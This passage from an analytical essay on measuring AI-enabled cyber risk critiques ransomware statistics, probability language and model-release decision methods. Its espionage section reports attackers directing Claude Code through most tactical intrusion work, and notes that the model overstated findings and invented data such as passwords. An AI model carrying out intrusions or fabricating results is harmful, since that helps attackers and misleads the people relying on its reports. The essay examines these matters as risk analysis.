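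The headline success rate has no stated margin of error, and the large number of runs makes it look more precise than it is. Each challenge accounts for about 25 runs, and the model tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same challenges, so the runs are not independent. If they were, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. If we instead treat the 50 challenges as a sample of possible challenges, each run equally often, the margin is at least 8 points. The model solved none of the 12 hard challenges, but that result is compatible with being able to solve up to 22% of such challenges.

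### Stating a limit as a probability

AI companies often promise extra precautions once a model gives attackers "meaningful" or "significant" help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 report by Jackson, Raman and colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley, criticizes such thresholds as vague and often lacking a clear baseline. It also objects that companies treat them as yes-or-no tests when the risk is a matter of probability.

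A few companies have given numbers, but for different quantities. The AI company Magic set its limit at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. A 2023 draft from OpenAI proposed a limit at a doubling of an attacker's productivity on key tasks, but the company later dropped it. xAI refers to events that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An AI model could cross any one of these limits without crossing the others.

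Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to connect test results with harm, and cite SaferAI's work as an example. In a case study of phishing, they consider how AI makes messages more realistic, more personal and more numerous, how it automates the equipment behind them, and how defenders use AI to stop the messages. The case study is meant to show how to turn such observations into measurable variables, not to propose a single limit.

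Phishing is a good case for a network because its variables affect one another. Suppose criminals send 1,000 messages, filters let through 10%, and 2% of the people who receive one fall for it, which gives 2 victims. AI then triples the number of messages and doubles the share of recipients who fall for them, while better filters let through only 5%, which gives 3,000 × 5% × 4% = 6 victims. But if the messages are also realistic enough that 10% still get past the new filters, there are 12 victims. An arrow in the network from message quality to filter performance would represent this dependence, but experts would have to estimate more probabilities.

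| Work | What it estimates | Main evidence | How it states uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Expected yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, with unchanged defenses | Nine human experts for one scenario, simulated experts for the others | A distribution for each scenario |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | How much AI lowers the cost of an attack's hardest stages | Over 12,000 recorded attempts and 50 tests | Headline success rates without ranges |
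| Jackson and colleagues | How AI changes the risk from phishing, including countermeasures | Threat reports, tests and expert judgment | Probabilities for each variable, updated as evidence arrives |

SaferAI's distributions can show how a limit based on probability would work. Suppose a regulator accepts no more than a 5% chance that ransomware against smaller companies causes more than $2 billion of damage in an average year. The simulated experts' estimates put the 95th percentile at $1.7 billion for the AI of late 2025, which is within the limit, and at $2.9 billion for the saturated level, which exceeds it. This rule is much clearer than one that forbids "meaningful" help, but the result depends on who supplied the estimates and on the upper tail, which SaferAI considers a weak part of its method. The human panel's totals were sometimes more than ten times as high, and with totals like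 those, even the AI of late 2025 would probably have exceeded the limit.

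## Headline figures and official judgments

SaferAI published its equations and ranges, so readers can work out where its estimates are weak. Most people learn about the subject from a percentage in a news story or a sentence in an official assessment, which gives them much less to check. They can evaluate such claims by asking what the source counted, what baseline it used, what range it gave, and what evidence would show it was wrong.

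### "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks"

In April 2025, two researchers from the MIT Sloan School of Management and two people from the company Safe Security published a working paper on ransomware, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks (2,272 of 2,811) to criminals who use AI. The 2,272 are all the attacks it records for eight criminal groups in 2024, including 815 by LockBit.

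The paper therefore classified groups rather than attacks. Hutchins, the security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, summed up the rule as counting any group known to use AI "for anything in any capacity". He added that the paper never explained how it determined which groups used AI. Under this rule, if a gang once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all its attacks count, including those carried out without AI.

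The 80.83% appears to be eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups, not of all ransomware attacks. A later table in the paper lists ten groups whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Leaving out two of them, Play and Medusa, gives exactly 2,272. Elsewhere the paper puts the ten groups' share of all attacks at almost 80%. If that is right, the eight carried out about 65% of all attacks. The later table also describes all ten groups as "AI associated", which would make the AI-associated share of the 2,811 attacks 100%.

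The result depends heavily on which groups are on the list, and it falls to 52% without LockBit. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is not evidence about 2024. The evidence is better for two of the eight groups. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that FunkSec acknowledged using AI to develop part of its code and that leaked chats show members of Black Basta discussing ChatGPT for phishing messages. Those two groups carried out about 9% of the 2,811 attacks, and nothing shows that AI was used in each one.

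The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said he monitored many of the groups and they did not use AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Hutchins said the same of groups he had tracked. He also objected that some of the groups had disbanded before 2023. That objection applies to the paper's examples of AI-powered ransomware, not to the eight groups behind the 80.83%. The paper's data for 2023 and 2024 include attacks by all eight.

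MIT Sloan took the paper down later in 2025 and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The school also removed references to the paper from an article on its site, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that the paper's main points were that ransomware attacks increasingly use AI, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies can prepare.

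The paper's data don't support the first of these points. Applying the same rule to its 2023 figures gives 2,262 attacks out of 2,751, or 82%, so the supposed AI share fell slightly in 2024. The fall isn't evidence that criminals were using AI less, because the rule treats a group as an AI user in every year, regardless of when it started using AI.

The claim also grew stronger with repetition. The body of the paper refers to attacks by groups that use AI, but its summary describes AI as driving the attacks. By September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) was describing the attacks as "powered by artificial intelligence" and the criminals as deploying AI that could run whole campaigns by itself. The original paper has no baseline, so even if AI had played some part in every attack, this would not show that it had caused any additional attacks.

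A figure from the security company CrowdStrike may have a similar weakness. CSIS cites the company's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025, and points out that most of these attacks used existing methods. The wording suggests that CrowdStrike classifies attackers rather than attacks. If so, its count can rise while the total number of attacks stays the same. Suppose 100 groups make 10 attacks each in both years. If 20 of the groups use AI in the first year and 38 in the second, attacks by AI-enabled groups rise by 90%, from 200 to 380, while the total stays at 1,000.

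### An espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent to break into other organizations' systems. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of "all tactical work" by itself.

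Other accounts applied this figure to something other than the tactical work. Anthropic's shorter announcement said AI performed 80% to 90% of the campaign, and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) gave the same share for "the intrusion lifecycle". The difference matters because people chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. If building it took months, AI's share of the whole campaign could be much lower than its share of the tactical work.

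Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work, and AI's share of the work depends on which unit is used. In its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes, and for two to six hours while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. AI's share of the time was therefore between 86% and 99%. Its share of the decisions to move from one stage of the attack to the next was close to zero, because people approved the use of exploits and stolen passwords and chose which data to take.

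None of these shares is a measure of uplift. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and people's workload falls by the same proportion, the same staff can run

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

times as many attacks. That is 5 times as many at 80% and 10 times as many at 90%, so even this narrow range leaves a factor of two. The workload may also fall by much less. Suppose a team needs 100 hours for an intrusion without AI. With AI, the team still spends 50 hours on planning, approving and checking, while the AI does what would take people 450 hours, most of it work that an expert would have skipped. AI now does 90% of the work, but the team can run only twice as many intrusions. Some waste of this kind did occur. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

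The campaign doesn't provide a useful success rate either. If "a handful" means four out of 30, the rate is 13%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 31%. To estimate uplift, we would also need to know how often the same group breaks into comparable targets without AI.

Anthropic inferred that AI did 80% to 90% of the work from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. A day after the announcement, it corrected the peak rate from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person typing commands, so it still points to automation. It is weaker evidence of AI's share of the work, because the attackers relied mostly on standard tools such as network scanners and password crackers, which automated much of this work long before AI agents existed.

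CSIS accepts that the case was significant but calls it "not a widespread operational reality" and notes that the attackers were probably state-backed. It considers a breach of nine Mexican government agencies more representative. In that breach, one skilled person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster but directed every stage. The share of the work that AI does is also a poor guide to uplift. AI may have added more to what this lone attacker could achieve than to what a well-staffed state group could, even though it worked less independently in the Mexican case.

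Anthropic argues that the case probably reflects how attackers use other advanced AI models too, though it acknowledges that it can observe only Claude. CSIS has the better argument about how common such attacks were at the time. But CSIS wrote while Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies, so its assessment is not a reason to dismiss the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026.

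Outsiders have little information for checking the 80% to 90% figure, because Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no technical traces of the attack. The company did share information with authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organizations. The case is good evidence that AI agents could carry out most steps of a real intrusion in 2025, but the percentage adds very little to that evidence.

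### A ratio more certain than its inputs

The Longterm Wiki's *Cyber Offense-Defense Balance Model* gives a ratio of 1.45 in favor of offense, with a range of 1.2 to 1.8. It is an unreviewed web page and not evidence about AI, but it is a useful example because readers can find its problems from its own numbers.

One of its inputs has a wider range, from 1.3 to 2.5, so the top is 1.9 times the bottom, compared with 1.5 times for the resulting ratio. Multiplying independent factors can only widen the relative range. If the ratio is proportional to this input, it should run from about 1.05 to 2.0 even if every other input is known exactly. A narrower range is possible if the inputs' errors offset one another or the model averages its inputs, but the page would need to include a justification for that.

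The page's table also lists scanning for weaknesses as "+300% offense", although its own rates for scanning fall from 5% to 3% once it includes defenders' use of AI. A page about the offense-defense balance should give the change from 5% to 3%, because the +300% figure measures only what attackers gain if nobody responds.

The page gives a possible bias of 20% to 40%. If the true ratio is 40% lower than the estimate, it is 0.87, which favors defense. If instead the estimate is 1.4 times the true ratio, the corrected central figure is still slightly above 1, but the low end of the range falls to 0.86. On either reading, the stated range of 1.2 to 1.8 does not cover this possible error.

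### Official judgments in calibrated words

British intelligence analysts usually state probabilities in words with fixed meanings. The scale, called the probability yardstick, comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for the government's analysts. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives its seven bands. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, uses six of them:

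| Term | Approximate probability | Example from the NCSC's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | AI will lead to more frequent and more intense cyber threats |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% | More states and other groups will gain access to AI-enabled tools for intrusion |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% | There will be technical surprises |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defenses lag or stay the same |
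| Unlikely | 25% to 35% | Someone will develop fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% | None |
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defense by 2027 |

The yardstick removes much of the confusion that Morgan found among the EPA's advisers about what "likely" means. It also stops analysts from writing that something "might" happen without saying how probable it is. By contrast, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls AI a "turning point" with "near-term risks and long-term potential", which no later event could disprove.

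The government prefers words to numbers because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgments that mostly don't rest on quantitative data. But a range such as "25% to 35%" would avoid that problem just as well, and readers wouldn't need to look up what the words mean.

The gaps between the bands cover about 30 of the 100 percentage points, so an analyst who thinks that something has a 50% chance has no term for it. The lowest band, "remote chance", is a bigger problem because it covers very different risks, including both a 5% chance and a 1-in-10,000 chance. For an attack that would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $500 million in the first case and $1 million in the second.

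A probability also leaves out the size of the effect. The NCSC's judgment that an increase in the frequency of threats is "almost certain" would be correct whether the frequency rose by 1% or tripled. In the five-factor example, an official could accurately report that AI has "likely" increased harm, since the probability was 65%, but readers would not learn that the 90% interval ran from a fall of about two thirds to nearly a sevenfold rise.

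Some economic forecasts are even less specific. In *Who Pays?*, a 2026 analysis for CSIS, Surnow warns that AI-powered cyberattacks could cost economies billions and that past losses "could multiply", but she gives no calculation or probability. Her examples include North Korea's 2025 theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, so losses in the billions would not by themselves show that AI had made anything worse.

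One remedy is to attach the probability to a specific event. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for Britain's national risk register estimates the chance of a "reasonable worst-case scenario". For cyberattacks, it combines the attackers' intent and capability with the targets' vulnerability into one percentage. Specifying the scenario makes the size of the event clear, but the method still has the earlier problem that attackers prefer vulnerable targets.

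People can easily drop a judgment's conditions when they repeat it. The NCSC gave a 40% to 50% chance that critical systems would become more vulnerable, assuming that defenses lagged or did not change. It didn't estimate how probable that assumption was. If the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and critical systems would not become more vulnerable otherwise, the overall probability is 20% to 25%. Stating the assumption is still good practice, and the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* ask analysts to distinguish judgments based on information from those based only on assumptions.

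A probability doesn't show how easily new evidence could change it, so the British system has separate ratings of high, moderate and low confidence. Suppose one analyst's 65% is based on the equivalent of 65 successes in 100 cases, and another's on the equivalent of 1.3 in 2. After one more failure, the first probability falls to 64%, which is still "likely", while the second falls to 43%, which is only a "realistic possibility". The NCSC's published assessment attaches no confidence ratings to its judgments, so readers can't tell how easily new evidence could change them.

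### Checking official forecasts

With a fixed scale, anyone can in principle check an agency's record by counting how many of its "almost certain" judgments come true. Five of the six key judgments in the May 2025 assessment include that phrase, but many are worded too loosely to score, such as the judgment that poor security will almost certainly increase attackers' opportunities to misuse AI.

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. That period has ended, but nobody can say with confidence whether the forecast was right, because the number of attacks could have risen or fallen for other reasons and the NCSC did not estimate what would have happened without AI.

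The judgment that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely is more specific, but its wording is still open to dispute. If breaking through a simulated network, as two OpenAI models did in AISI's Zero Energy test, counts as "development", then something the NCSC gave a 25% to 35% chance has happened. The forecast's Brier score would be between 0.42 and 0.56, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. If only real attacks count, the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported doesn't qualify, because people approved its main steps. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" includes that year. Even one clear miss would be weak evidence against the NCSC's forecasting.

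| Claim | What the source counted | Baseline | Range | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues: 80.83% of ransomware attacks | All attacks by eight groups labeled as AI users, out of those by ten groups | None | None | Evidence that the groups didn't use AI, but not evidence about individual attacks |
| Anthropic: AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work | Work in an undefined unit, inferred from activity on its own system | None | 80% to 90%, with no stated probability | Detailed logs, once someone defines a unit of work |
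| Longterm Wiki: a ratio of 1.45 | Offense relative to defense | Inconsistent, since one entry leaves out AI defense | 1.2 to 1.8, narrower than one input | Its own inputs already conflict with the range |
| NCSC: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | The chance of one event | Not needed for a forecast of an event | 25% to 35% | Many similar forecasts with a poor record, if the wording is clear enough to score |

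## Decisions when no single distribution can be defended

Every forecast range depends on the calculation behind it being sound. In the five-factor example, correcting the baseline moved the best estimate from 1.44 to 0.96, and no distribution for the five factors would have accounted for that mistake. Competent analysts can also disagree about which equation is right. A company with a finished model still has to decide whether to release it.

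### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument for it is sound. If X means that a catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and we think that even then the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The formula gives

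10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into failures of theory, model and calculation. The programming error in the *AI 2027* forecast was a failure of calculation. A model of cyberattacks in which defenders never respond can fail as a model even if its arithmetic is correct.

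The correction makes little difference to moderate probabilities but can greatly raise very small ones. The five-factor example gave a 65% chance that AI had increased harm. If the equation has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the chance of increased harm is 50% in that case, the overall chance falls only to 63.5%. The example also put the chance of a 46-fold increase at about 1 in 8,000. If the equation has a 5% chance of being unsound, and an increase that large has a 2% chance in that case, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 900.

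Doubt about an argument tends to raise a calculated probability that is close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. It tends to lower one close to 100% for the same reason. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt might lower a probability as easily as raise it. A second argument helps if it is independent of the first, since both would have to fail for the conclusion to lose its support. Two models of AI-assisted attacks that rely on the same experts are not independent.

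The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), because the argument by definition provides no information about it. If the 2% in the last example were 0.1%, the answer would be about 1 in 5,900 instead of 1 in 900. Nobody has good grounds for choosing between the two percentages, so an honest analyst would report both answers.

### Keeping a set of distributions

In imprecise probability, the analyst keeps a set of distributions, each of which a reasonable person could hold, and calculates the probability of an outcome under every one. The lowest and highest results are called the lower and upper probabilities. A conclusion that holds under all of the distributions doesn't depend on which one is right.

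In the five-factor example, the two baselines (with medians of 1.44 and 0.96) and the four patterns of correlation considered earlier combine into eight distributions. The probability that AI has increased harm ranges from 48% to 69%, so the analysts can't even say that an increase is more likely than not. However, the mean is above 1 in all eight, ranging from 1.25 to 5.5. The hospital group in the earlier example, whose safeguard prevents 10% of losses that would be $1 million a year without AI, should therefore expect to save at least $125,000 a year. If the safeguard costs $100,000, it is worth buying under all eight distributions, even though the analysts still can't agree on whether AI favors offense.

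Choosing the set is a matter of judgment. A narrow set can exclude the truth, and a very wide one supports no conclusion. When the analyst assumed nothing about dependence, for example, the chance that harm had fallen could be anywhere from 0% to 91%. Keeping probabilities where the evidence supports them helps. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy. It builds 100 different model structures from the published literature and averages over uncertain parameters within each structure, but assigns no probabilities to the structures themselves. It then looks for the policy that would do least badly if the chosen structure were wrong, and this favors faster emissions cuts.

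### Regret, and a decision about releasing a model

Suppose an AI company has a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It can release the model to everyone, give it to selected defenders first, or withhold it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) distinguishes similar real-world options: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. The losses below are invented, in billions of dollars, and depend on how the offense-defense balance turns out.

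| Policy | Offense-favored future | Balanced future | Defense-favored future | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Defenders first | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Withholding | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's loss in a given future and the lowest loss that any listed policy would have had there. In the offense-favored future, withholding has the lowest loss, 5, so broad release has a regret of 10 − 5 = 5 and the defenders-first policy has a regret of 1. In the defense-favored future, broad release has the lowest loss, 1, and withholding has a regret of 5.

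Decision theorists agree on the first step, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). It is to discard any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. None of the three policies fails this test. To choose among the options that remain, there are three prominent rules:

- Expected welfare (here, expected loss) weights each future by its probability.
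- Maximin picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.
- Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

People sometimes confuse maximin and minimax regret, but they usually lead to different choices. Here defenders first and withholding tie under maximin, because the largest loss is 6 for both. If the loss from withholding in the defense-favored future were 5.9 instead of 6, maximin would select withholding, even though it does much worse than defenders first in the balanced and defense-favored futures. Minimax regret selects defenders first by a wide margin. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy with the climate, describes maximin as often too conservative.

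Expected loss leads to the same choice for a large range of probabilities. Let *o*, *b* and *d* be the probabilities of the offense-favored, balanced and defense-favored futures. Compared with broad release, defenders first saves 4 in the offense-favored future and costs 1 more in the defense-favored one, so it has the lower expected loss if

4*o* > *d*.

Broad release is as good as defenders first only if the defense-favored future is at least four times as probable as the offense-favored one. Defenders first also beats withholding if *o* < 2*b* + 4*d*, which is always true when *o* is below two thirds. So people whose estimates for the offense-favored future range from 21% to 66%, a factor of three, should all choose defenders first, however they divide the remaining probability.

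Zhang and Malacaria (2025), in *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, tested minimax regret on a company's choice of security measures. They simulated networks in which each measure's effectiveness could be up to 50% higher or lower than its central estimate. Minimax regret reduced the average risk by 6% to 10% compared with using the central estimates alone. Another rule, which minimizes the product of the risks across all scenarios, did as well or slightly better, and Zhang and Malacaria consider minimax regret too pessimistic in many cases. However, their test favors that conclusion because it averages risk over randomly drawn scenarios. Such an average gives every scenario a probability, and minimax regret is designed for people who don't trust such probabilities.

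### Whether a head start is real

The case for defenders first depends on the loss of 6 in the offense-favored future, which assumes that early access lets defenders protect themselves before attackers catch up. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance of this. Suppose defenders deploy their protection at a rate of μ per year, so that they take 1/μ years on average, and attackers find a comparable model elsewhere at a rate of λ. If both times are random with constant rates, the probability that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, and before a public release after τ years, is

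μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ).

With a one-year head start, the probability is only 11% if defenders take an average of two years and attackers three months. Even an unlimited head start would not raise it above 1 in 9.

Suppose a failed head start causes as much loss as broad release in the offense-favored future. At 11%, the average loss there is about 9.6 instead of 6. Defenders first is still the minimax-regret choice, though only narrowly, with a largest regret of 4.6 against 5 for each of the others. It now has a lower expected loss than broad release only if the defense-favored future is less than 0.44 times as probable as the offense-favored one, so the choice between them depends on the disagreement about probabilities that didn't matter before.

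Published analyses differ on whether attackers can get around restrictions on a new AI model. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, which favored early access for defenders, attackers stay one model behind for as long as the head start lasts. Public release gives both sides the new model and an embargo leaves both with the old one, so only early access can put defenders ahead. Commey lets attackers steal the model, copy its abilities or use a foreign one. If attackers can get the capabilities in these ways sooner than defenders can get them, restricting the model mostly delays the defenders. Which assumption is better depends on the attackers. A criminal without special resources may well have to wait for a downloadable model, but a state agency may not.

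### Robust decision making, step by step

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, which uses models to test policies rather than to predict the future. Analysts start with the policies and look for the conditions under which each would fail. The usual approach is to agree on the probabilities first and then calculate the best policy. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that under deep uncertainty the usual approach leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or to overconfident plans.

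In a small version for the release decision, the company could first state its goal of at least a 50% chance that defenders are protected in time, and propose a policy, such as a six-month head start. It would then test the policy in 12 futures, each with a different combination of how long the two sides take on average, using Commey's formula to calculate the chance of success in each.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers take 24 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
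|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 35% | 32% | 26% | 18% |
| 6 months | 57% | 52% | 43% | 32% |
| 3 months | 80% | 73% | 63% | 49% |

The policy meets the goal in 5 of the 12 futures. The next step is to describe the failures as simply as possible. The policy fails whenever defenders take 12 months or attackers are at least as fast as defenders.

The analysts can use that description to revise the policy. Extending the head start to a year meets the goal in only one more future, the one in the top left corner. If the company instead keeps the six months but pays for engineers who halve the defenders' deployment time, the policy meets the goal in 9 of the 12 futures. In the other three, attackers are still at least as fast as defenders, so no head start would be long enough and the company needs a different policy. The analysts then compare the costs, test the revised policies in new futures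 and repeat the process.

Real studies use hundreds or thousands of futures, and algorithms search the results for the conditions that best separate failure from success. Success in 9 of 12 futures does not mean a 75% chance of success, since nobody has said that the 12 futures are equally probable. But a company that knows its customers take a year to install updates has learned, without any forecast about AI, that the original plan would fail. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) hopes that working through such tests together can repair relations between experts, decision-makers and the public.

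### An application to AI release

These methods have had few applications to AI so far. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, says its author knows of nobody using them in AI governance. Commey's paper comes close, comparing four policies at 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including how fast each side finds substitutes, how much low-skilled criminals misuse the model, and how much defenders gain from wide participation.

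| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Public release of the model's weights, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then public release with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Access only through the developer | 18.3% |
| Public release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. They depend heavily on the ranges the analyst chooses. Access only through the developer is best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide. Someone arguing for or against open release could therefore choose ranges that produce a favorable percentage.

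The comparisons within the design are more useful. Allowing access only through the developer is best in 2.5% of combinations when low-skilled misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. How quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes has less effect, but the share still falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. Within these ranges, a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights would learn more from studying low-skilled criminals than foreign intelligence agencies.

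Counting wins also leaves out how badly a policy does when it loses. A policy that is best in 44% of futures could be disastrous in some of the others. Calculating each policy's largest regret and then redesigning the policies to avoid their worst failures would bring the exercise closer to full robust decision making.

### The Bayesian objection

Followers of Leonard Savage object that nobody can avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. A company that releases a model to defenders first instead of broadly acts as if the defense-favored future were less than four times as probable as the offense-favored one. If it believes otherwise, it has made a mistake, and if it has no opinion, it has chosen without considering the odds. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, similarly argues that risk management has to use probabilities when "doing nothing" is one of the options, even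 though they are often imprecise and contested. For the AI company, putting off the decision amounts to withholding the model.

The objection is right about minimax regret used alone. Suppose everyone agrees that the offense-favored future has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and that the other two are equally probable. The expected loss is then about 2.0 for broad release and 2.5 for defenders first. Minimax regret still selects defenders first, because it ignores the agreed probabilities.

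The company still doesn't need a single distribution. The inequality 4*o* > *d* is a much weaker claim about probabilities than "the offense-favored future has a probability of 35%", and people who could never agree on the 35% may all accept it. A sensible procedure is to find a policy with low regret, work out which probabilities would make another policy better, and ask whether anyone involved in the decision believes them. If someone does, and has reasons, the company has to weigh probabilities after all, but it now knows which ones affect its choice.

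### What the list leaves out

Regret also depends on which policies are being compared. Suppose the list gains a fourth policy, a worldwide halt to all AI with hacking ability, with losses of 0, 9 and 9. Its largest regret is 8, so it would not be recommended. But including it lowers the best possible loss in the offense-favored future from 5 to 0, which raises the largest regret of the defenders-first policy to 6. The largest regret of withholding stays at 5, so withholding becomes the recommended policy, even though neither policy's losses have changed.

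The usual reply is to list only policies the decision-maker can carry out. A single company can't impose a worldwide halt, so it shouldn't judge itself against one. This removes the most artificial cases, but the problem remains because people will also disagree about what is feasible. Comparing policies in pairs is safer. The condition for defenders first to beat withholding, *o* < 2*b* + 4*d*, is the same whether or not a halt is on the list.

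The choice of futures matters just as much. Suppose we add a future in which thieves copy the model from one of the selected defenders, with losses of 10 for broad release, 9 for defenders first and 2 for withholding. The largest regret of defenders first rises to 7, and withholding is again the preferred policy. Anyone who can invent a bad enough future can make any policy look unacceptable in this way. Still, robust decision making is partly meant to find such futures, and the company can calculate how probable the theft would have to be to change its decision. If the other three futures are equally probable, withholding has a lower expected loss than defenders first only if the chance of theft exceeds about 19%. The company can compare that figure with its defenders' security records, or improve their security before giving them the model.

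### Plans that change when an indicator does

An adaptive plan specifies a first action, the indicators to watch, the level of each indicator that triggers a change, and what the change will be. For the AI company, the first action could be six months of early access for selected defenders. If a downloadable model matches the company's own during that period, the company immediately opens access to all defenders, since waiting would then delay only them. If fewer than half of the selected defenders have deployed their protection after three months, the company sends engineers and extends the period.

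Such a plan favors first steps that the company can undo. The company can widen early access later, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The regret table leaves out this advantage of giving defenders access first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States, recommending that the country avoid strategic disaster whatever course advanced AI takes and keep as many long-term options open as possible.

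Adaptive plans can also work when forecasts are wrong. Most biosecurity experts in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected AI to match virologists on a laboratory test only after 2030, but it did so within months. A plan to strengthen safeguards in 2030 would have been years late, while a plan to strengthen them when AI reached that level would have worked without a forecast.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios with observable triggers. One of its examples is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. This is fairly easy to measure as a time horizon and may be close. METR's November 2026 figures put the horizon at up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in less than six months. The other example, the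 automation of more than half of AI research, has the same weakness as Anthropic's figure for AI's share of an espionage campaign, since both depend on the unit of work.

Choosing the trigger level requires care, since false alarms are costly. Suppose the company has given defenders early access through its own servers, and that if it cuts them off in time, its losses will be the same as if it had withheld the model. It has an alarm that sounds in 80% of offense-favored futures and in 10% of the others. If the offense-favored future started with a probability of 20%, an alarm raises it to

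(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 67%.

Withholding access is better only if the probability is above two thirds, so the company should leave the defenders' access in place even after a fairly reliable alarm. If the probability started at 40%, however, the alarm raises it to 84%, and the company should cut off access. Setting a trigger therefore requires some of the probabilities that the plan was meant to avoid, although rough estimates may be enough.

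Late alarms are as big a problem as false ones. The LessWrong proposal warns that when everyone involved has reasons to keep secrets, an indicator may change only when it is time to act. Most annual statistics on cyberattacks would come out far too late for a six-month plan, so the company would need to arrange faster reporting from the defenders before giving them the model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use triggers of a kind, since each has committed to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of capability. Mengesha criticizes these triggers for being internal to each company and separate for each type of hazard, so nobody knows what the others would do in a crisis that involves several companies or hazards. The paper proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file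 their plans in advance, including the resources they would commit. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Mengesha concedes that companies have reasons to resist, since a precise trigger limits their freedom and most of the benefit goes to others. A regulator could start smaller by asking each company to name one indicator, one level and one action for its next cyber-capable model.
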